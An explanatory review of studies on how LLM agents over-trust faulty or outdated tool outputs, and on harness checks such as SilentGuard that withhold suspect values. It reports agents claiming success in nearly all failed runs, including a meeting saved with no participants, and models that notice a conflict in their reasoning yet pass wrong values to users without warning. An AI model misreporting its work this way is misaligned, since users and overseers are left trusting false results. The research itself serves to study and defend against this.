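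In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". The tool definition that comes with the agent's next request lists the new name, but the agent still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request, ignores the field it doesn't recognise and saves a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

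The researchers built two versions each of a calendar, a task list and a mail service, differing in one detail at a time. Six models did the same final task with no experience, with experience of the current version, or with experience of the other version. The models could always find the documentation with one search. The incomplete form of the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, for example whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest.

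| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The table shows the share of final tasks that the agents completed correctly. The agents did worse with outdated experience than with none, and their success rate fell from 46% to 26% when they had ten earlier tasks instead of one. With complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

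These agents overlooked the change and rarely rejected evidence of it. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before they first wrote to the service, whether or not their experience was still valid. Agents that used the old method and then read back what the service had saved corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs.

Skipping the documentation can be sensible when tools seldom change. Placing an instruction to read it next to the request raised success with outdated experience to 99% when the documentation was complete, but it also raised the number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task when the experience was valid. If a service changed once in 100 tasks, the instruction would take roughly 130 extra calls for each failure it prevented. That might be worthwhile for a payment but not for a calendar entry. Saving calls doesn't justify the error in the "guests" example,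 because the new name was already in the tool definition. In tests of that kind, success with outdated experience was still only 49%.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that type commands into a computer terminal. These agents had no earlier experience with the tasks, so their expectations came from training. The researchers had GPT-5.5 solve each task and list what its solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed one of those conditions without telling the agents, making sure the task could still be solved.

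The average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Models that did better on the original tasks didn't reliably have smaller drops. On the first set, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%.

Many of these agents noticed the change and still failed. A judge model read the runs on the changed tasks and recorded how far each agent got.

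| Agent | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised its approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

Grok noticed the change about as often as GPT-5.5 did, but it was much less likely to work out what had changed. The comparison may favor GPT-5.5, because the judge was based on it and the tasks were limited to ones it could solve. But the pattern is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that agents do much better once someone tells them what has gone wrong.

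When Singh and colleagues told agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered 72% of their lost performance on the first set of tasks. Xu, Yin and colleagues told agents only that the service had been updated and that the documentation had the details, and success rose from 46% to 50%. Part of the reason for the difference is that agents in the second study still had to find out what had changed, and most didn't try.

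### One miscalibration or two?

The same kind of model can accept a calculator's wrong sum and reject a correct search result. One possible explanation is that the model applies a single level of trust to its tools, which is too high in some cases and too low in others. The threshold experiment in mathematics fits this explanation, because moving the threshold made one error less common and the other more common.

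The same model can both accept a tool's faulty output and overlook a real change, which is hard to explain by how much it trusts tools overall. GPT-5.6 Luna was among the models that gave wrong counts when Dip and colleagues' simulated catalogue ignored a filter, and it also wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss still ran PayPal. Trusting tools more would not fix the wrong counts, and trusting them less would make Luna even more likely to rely on what it learned about PayPal in training.

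A better explanation is that models weigh a tool's return against their own expectation, which is stronger in some tasks than in others. A model accepts almost any plausible count of the records in a catalogue because it has little reason to expect a particular number. It may doubt a correct report of what year it is or who runs a country, since it already strongly expects a specific answer. Soni's finance results fit this explanation, as do the mathematics results, where the model had often worked out its own answer before the program returned one.

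Models are right to weigh a tool's result against what they expected, as Bayes' rule does, but they use the wrong weights. They seem to give a remembered fact nearly the same weight however old it is, and they have little information about how often a particular tool fails. These are separate gaps, and filling one doesn't fill the other. A warning that tools can be wrong might help with the catalogue, but it would give Gemini another reason to call the news fake.

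Whether a model calls a tool also seems to be separate from whether it accepts the result. In ToolFailBench, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 3.1 8B failed to call the tool at similar rates (19.9% and 20.6%). But Qwen ignored the result in 0.7% of cases and Llama in 30.4%, a difference that a single score for "trust in tools" would hide.

Training can make models better at handling change. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on terminal tasks, half of them with changed conditions. It then succeeded on 29.5% of new tasks with changed conditions, compared with 11.1% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks. It also did slightly better on unchanged tasks, succeeding on 59.8% instead of 56.9%. But the experiment didn't test whether the model had also become more willing to believe a faulty tool.

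## From suspicion to action: what makes agents stop passing on wrong values

Better weights help only if the agent acts on them. In several experiments, agents doubted the value a tool returned, sometimes worked out the correct one, and still gave the user the wrong one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* provides the most detailed evidence and also tests several remedies.

### Corrupted searches, summaries and sums

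The researchers gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents) and a code executor that runs short programs. They changed only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer.

The web-search test had 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a fixed wrong answer and remove the right one. For example, an agent asked who the German chancellor was would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who had left the job. In the sub-agent's summaries, the researchers replaced one headline claim with a false one, such as that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses convolution instead of attention. The code executor multiplied or divided every number it printed by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the 300 arithmetic problems, it also reversed the sign.

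The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a corrupted value the agent has seen reaches its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
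| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of overreliance. An agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept what a search finds, and here every search found the same wrong answer. It has much less reason to accept a wrong result for arithmetic it can do itself. Four GPT models solved 85–94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the corrupted result in 49–60% of the problems they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted it in only 7%, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

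Agents were better at rejecting conspicuous errors. They adopted 56.3% of the corrupted sums that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. Asking the executor to print the number 1 would have exposed either kind of error, because it would have returned the corrupting factor instead. When the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption dropped to 12.6%.

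Stronger models did somewhat better on a 90-question version of the search test. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49–59% and override rates of 33–40%. Six other models did longer tasks in which they had to find a fact and then calculate with it. Their accuracy fell from over 98% to 20–26% when both tools returned wrong values.

### Facts that change and facts that don't

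The search questions came with labels for how often their answers change, which helps separate real-world change from a wrong search result. If a result contradicts what the model remembers about a fast-changing fact, the fact may have changed since the model learned it. If the result contradicts a fact that never changes, either the result or the model's memory must be wrong.

| How often the answer changes | Adoption rate | Override rate |
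|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

Adoption rises with the speed of change, as it should, but models also know fewer of the fast-changing answers, which would produce the same pattern. The override rate, which covers only answers the models knew, hardly varies. If models considered whether a fact could have changed, they would give up their answers much less readily in the first row than in the last. For example, all 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the corrupted results.

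The averages hide opposite patterns. Gemini 3.7 Flash's override rate was lower for facts that never change (17%) than for fast-changing ones (34%), which is the sensible direction. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was higher for facts that never change (86%) than for fast-changing ones (66%).

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Models often pass on a wrong value even after noticing a problem. In runs where two Qwen models adopted a corrupted number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of one model's runs and 96% of the other's, and it contained the correct answer in 73% and 64%, respectively. The first model never warned the user in these runs, and the second did so in 7%.

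Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a corrupted search result or calculation included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

The Qwen figures may overstate how often models notice the problem, because "conflict" included remarks about rounding and formatting. For two GPT models, the reasoning mentioned a conflict with the code executor in only 4% and 14% of cases, but the researchers could read only summaries of that reasoning. Most models also made more tool calls when returns were corrupted, especially with the code executor. The extra calls are weaker evidence of doubt, but they don't depend on what a model writes down.

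The instructions may partly explain why models reported values they doubted. They told the models to use the executor and to end with a line containing a final number, so a model could take its job to be reporting the tool's output. When the same wrong numbers appeared in the user's message instead, six models' average adoption rate dropped from 40.2% to 1.8%. The available tools and the form of the conversation also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Adoption of wrong search results showed no such drop (75.4% and 77.4%), perhaps because a model can't redo a search the way it can redo a sum.

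### Prompts, labels and training

The researchers tried adding three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" tells the model to weigh the return against its own knowledge, "verify" tells it to seek independent evidence when the two conflict, and "disclose" tells it to report the conflict and explain its choice. Each cell in the table shows two averages across six models, first accuracy when returns are correct and then the adoption rate when they are corrupted.

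| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The "Compare" prompt lowered adoption most for searches and summaries, but it also made models reject some correct returns. Nearly all of the lost accuracy in web search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. This model also received corrupted search results far less often under the prompt, which suggests that it was answering from memory instead of searching. The prompt was most useful for facts that never change, where it lowered adoption by 12.6 points and accuracy by 1.7, compared with 4.3 and 3.6 for fast-changing facts.

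The "Verify" prompt preserved accuracy when the tool returned correct values, and the researchers prefer it as a starting point. The search test probably understates how useful it is, because the prompt tells the agent to look for independent evidence, but every further search returned the same wrong answer. An agent with access to a separate source could do better.

"Disclose" barely changed adoption, but it could still be useful, because an answer that gives the wrong value with a warning still counts as adopting it.

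Reliability labels had a small effect. When the prompt told models to consider the labels, average adoption was 70.3% with each search result labeled "low" and 74.9% with each labeled "high". Models still adopted 71.5% of results with a stated reliability of 0.10, although taking that number literally would have meant rejecting most of them. No label had a clear effect when the prompt didn't tell models to consider it.

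Training did no better. The researchers fine-tuned three models on examples or rewarded them for correct answers. The largest improvement that kept most of the accuracy came from training Qwen3-30B to prefer answers that resisted a corrupted return, which lowered adoption from 83.1% to 78.4% and accuracy with correct returns from 92.8% to 91.1%. For GPT-OSS-20B, training on examples that included successful resistance raised adoption from 68.8% to 78.6%. These experiments were small, with 327 pairs of answers for Qwen and 258 examples for GPT-OSS, so they are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could achieve.

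### A signal inside the model

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained it to distinguish correct numbers returned by the code executor from corrupted ones, using only returns the model went on to accept. Given one return of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% to 100% of the time in three models.

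So the models' internal states differed even when their answers showed no sign of distrust. But the task was arithmetic, which the models could mostly do unaided, and some of the corrupted numbers were wrong by as much as a factor of a hundred. A model that has never seen a catalogue has no internal information about how many records the catalogue holds, so a probe would have no signal to find if a tool returned the wrong count.

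The researchers tried to use such a signal to steer the model, adding the average difference between its activations for corrupted and correct returns to its activations as it wrote. For Qwen3-30B, weak steering lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with corrupted returns from 23% to 29%, with no loss when returns were correct. The strongest steering lowered adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%. For Gemma-4-31B, the same weak steering lowered accuracy with corrupted returns from 17% to 7%, and steering in the opposite direction raised it. Adding this difference evidently doesn't simply make a model more distrustful.

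### Counting the same records three ways

SilentGuard, a program by Dip and colleagues, runs in the harness and tests each tool return. The program, rather than the model, decides whether the model can use that return.

Li and colleagues found silent faults in 11 public research APIs in their survey. Ten of these ignored a slightly misnamed filter and returned the count of all records, which Li and colleagues call a "silent drop". The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Dip and colleagues could test 14 APIs for incomplete results, and six returned fewer records than requested without an error. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo.

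SilentGuard's main test needs no correct answer to compare with. Let $N$ be the count an API returns, and let $A$ and $B$ be two conditions. Every record that meets $A$ either meets $B$ or doesn't, so

$$N(A\land B)+N(A\land\lnot B)=N(A)$$

Suppose an agent asks how many samples in a catalogue both passed quality control and came from tumours. In truth, 150 samples passed, and 60 of those came from tumours. The harness sends two extra queries, one for samples that passed but did not come from tumours and one for all samples that passed. The table shows what the harness would receive under different faults.

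| What the server does | Passed, tumour | Passed, not tumour | Passed | Do they add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 60 | 90 | 150 | Yes |
| Ignores the tumour filter | 150 | 150 | 150 | No |
| Adds one to every count | 61 | 91 | 151 | No |
| Ignores the word "not" | 60 | 60 | 150 | No, although 60 is right |
| Counts 10 "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours | 70 | 80 | 150 | Yes, although 70 is wrong |

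The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, which takes at most six extra queries in these tasks. The last two rows show that the test can reject a correct count when the fault affects only the extra queries, and that it can't detect a wrong count that is consistent with the server's other answers.

### Advice, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tried several ways of using the test. Seven open models counted records in a simulated catalogue with six kinds of lasting fault. The first three columns of figures are for runs with a fault, and the last is for runs without one.

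| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Added a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Added a warning, with a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did almost nothing to stop agents from passing on wrong values, although they seem to have noticed it. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 in runs with a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents still gave a count because that was the task. Allowing them to give no count accounted for most of the reduction in wrong answers, which supports the suspicion that instructions explain part of the behaviour in the overreliance study. But the effect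 varied between models. With both the warning and the permission, the rate of wrong answers was 0% for one model and 59% for another.

Permission without a test didn't help (73.3% of answers were wrong), and neither did enforcement without a test. When a judge model could block returns but could examine only the return itself, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. That fell to 6.1% when the judge also saw the extra queries. Kraishan's prompt to check each result may also have failed because it came without a test.

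The 1.7% is low partly because SilentGuard accepts only a count that has passed its test. If the agent gives any other count, the harness rejects it twice and then answers "cannot be determined" itself. Hiding the failed value also matters. In a version that applied a similar rule but left the value visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, often because agents kept trying other queries until one passed and then reported that count.

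Some newer models act on a warning alone, which complicates the case for enforcement. With only a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly from 59.0% to 63.2%, so a developer can't assume a warning will work even within one model family. The warning also lowered Sol's accuracy without faults from 98.6% to 77.8%. With SilentGuard, all three models gave at most 1.4% wrong answers and kept or improved their accuracy without faults.

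### What withholding loses

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. It also loses correct answers, which fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost answers probably came from the fault that ignores "not", where the original count is usually right and only the test's own query fails.

Whether withholding an answer is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a correct one. On these faults, withholding beats doing nothing if the harm is more than about a fifth of the benefit. In a second test, agents had to list the matching records, and the designers hadn't planned for the faults. There, the harm had to be nearly twice the benefit for withholding to be better.

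The test also misses many faults it wasn't built to catch. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on 216 count tasks without an agent. The server's count was wrong in 132 tasks. SilentGuard let 53 of these through because they were consistent with the server's other answers. An alternative that tried to repair failed counts returned more correct counts (79 instead of 41) but also 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of those as verified, so a user would have had no reason to doubt them.

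Agents recovered much better on nine real APIs, where Dip and colleagues gave them documentation with one misspelled filter name. With SilentGuard, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, and wrong ones fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. Nearly all of this improvement came from a much simpler check, which compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects unknown names before sending it. A mistake that would have passed silently then produces an explicit error, often with the valid names. Agents already handle this kind of failure well, and they correct the request. Used alone, this check gave 70.8% correct answers.

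It can't help when a valid name has an invalid value. In a test where the documentation gave dates in the wrong format, 97.1% of unguarded answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

The checks add time and tokens. When a fault was present, a run took 18.9 seconds and used about 9,100 tokens with SilentGuard, compared with 9.2 seconds and 3,200 tokens without it. A judge model took 47.2 seconds.

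### Why warnings worked better elsewhere

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about advice. Its software learns rules from correct returns, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in a return matches the one in the request. When a return breaks a rule, the software leaves it in place and adds a note, which the agent may ignore, naming the broken rule and listing alternative tools.

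They tested this on 80 of the harder tasks in ToolMaze, the benchmark where tasks chain tools together and most silent faults are obvious. Across four models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model, from another company, completed 20 of the 80 tasks, up from 5.

In Dip and colleagues' catalogue, the rule-learning software Outcome Monitors left 72.2% of answers wrong when it could only warn agents, hardly better than no guard. This is weak evidence about whether warnings help, because the agents seldom received any. The software flagged only 3.5% of runs with faults, since a plausible count breaks no learned rule. Letting it block returns changed little (70.9% wrong). On ToolMaze, where the faults were easier to see, the success rate was 23.2% with a checklist prompt, 30.5% with Outcome Monitors and 36.0% with SilentGuard. SilentGuard had no exact test to enforce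 there, so it also only warned. Its advantage came from repeating each suspicious call once, which cleared some temporary faults.

Detection is only part of the explanation, because the warning in the catalogue came from a good test and still did little. The cases also differed in what an agent could do next. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran 114 pairs of tasks in which every return carried a generic warning. Agents completed 29 tasks with no warning, 30 with a warning that listed no other tools, and 43 with a warning that listed some. Almost all of the improvement came from one of the two models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Dip and colleagues saw a similar effect when their warning also named tools for recovering, with wrong answers falling from 70.1% to 37.2%.

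A warning seems to work when it includes an alternative, such as using another tool or giving no answer. An agent told only that "this may be wrong" still has the same number and is still being asked for one.

Advice can also do harm. On 114 pairs of runs without faults, the monitor raised 16 false alarms across 14 of them. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. The monitor was also worse at detecting unfamiliar faults. It caught about 46% across eight kinds of fault that another author had written from real incidents, compared with about 80% of ToolMaze's own. It mostly missed errors inside plausible text.

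### When a check blocks a real event

Enforcement is only as good as the check behind it. SilentGuard therefore withholds a value only when it considers the check reliable enough. If a learned check has held on $n$ correct returns, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

SilentGuard sets the rate $\hat\alpha$ to zero for exact checks, such as the count identity. When a check fails, it repeats the call once. If the check fails again, it withholds the value if $\hat\alpha$ is at most 1% and otherwise only warns. A learned check needs at least 98 correct returns to qualify for withholding. No learned check in the experiments had more than 52, so SilentGuard withheld values that failed exact checks and only warned about values that failed learned ones.

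That division is sensible, but the formula would not preserve it for long. Suppose a harness had recorded the price of American crude oil for a year, about 250 trading days, and derived the rule that the price is always positive. The formula would put the rule's false-alarm rate at 1/252, or 0.4%. When oil settled below zero in April 2020, the harness would have withheld a correct price, and repeating the call wouldn't have helped.

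The formula assumes that the next correct return will resemble earlier ones, which isn't true when a rare event occurs. It also ignores how common faults are. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate just meets the formula's bar for withholding values, but when wrong returns are rare, most of the values it withholds will be correct. The harness should instead estimate how likely a return that fails the check is to be wrong, and compare that probability with a threshold based on how harmful it is to withhold a correct value or pass on a wrong one.

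Exact checks mostly avoid this problem for the same reason that a real slump left the copper agent's equations balanced. If 500 new samples arrived overnight, all three counts would reflect them and still add up.

Even an exact identity depends on assumptions about the data. If 10 of the 150 samples that passed quality control had no recorded tissue type, a working server might return 60 tumours, 80 non-tumours and a total of 150. The sum would be 140, and SilentGuard would withhold a correct count. The sum can also differ from the total if records arrive between queries or the server only estimates its totals. Dip and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their identity held on all 25 queries they tried on live services, which is encouraging, but a test that small could easily miss a problem that affects one query in fifty.

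When an exact check fails, it proves that the server didn't answer at least one of the queries as the check assumes. This is usually a good reason to withhold the answer, even though the particular value may still be right. Passing the check doesn't prove that the value is right.

### Choosing a response

In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 calls return wrong prices. A missed error costs 5,000 dollars and rejecting a correct price costs 2,000. The detector catches nine of the wrong prices and flags 1% of the correct ones. Suppose also that an exact check would catch the same nine with no false alarms, and that a person can settle any alarm correctly for 20 dollars.

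| Response to an alarm | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Release the value anyway | 50,000 |
| Withhold it, using the detector with 1% false alarms | 204,800 |
| Withhold it, using the exact check | 5,000 |
| Ask a person, using the detector with 1% false alarms | 7,200 |

Withholding is the worst response with one check and the best with the other. Asking a person makes the imperfect detector useful, because a false alarm then costs 20 dollars instead of 2,000. In this example, asking is cheaper than releasing every value as long as each question costs less than about 410 dollars. But people can be slow or wrong, and they may learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false. None of these experiments included a person the agent could ask.

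The table leaves out warning the agent and disclosing the problem to the user because their drawbacks depend on what the recipient does. A warning suits a doubtful tool result when the agent can try another source. Disclosure suits a report to someone who can check the value before relying on it. If the agent is about to place an order, telling the user afterwards is too late, so the harness should hold the order until someone has settled whether the value is right.

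A harness can also stop the agent from acting on a doubtful value while saving the value, much as NASA's software flagged the low Antarctic ozone readings without deleting them.
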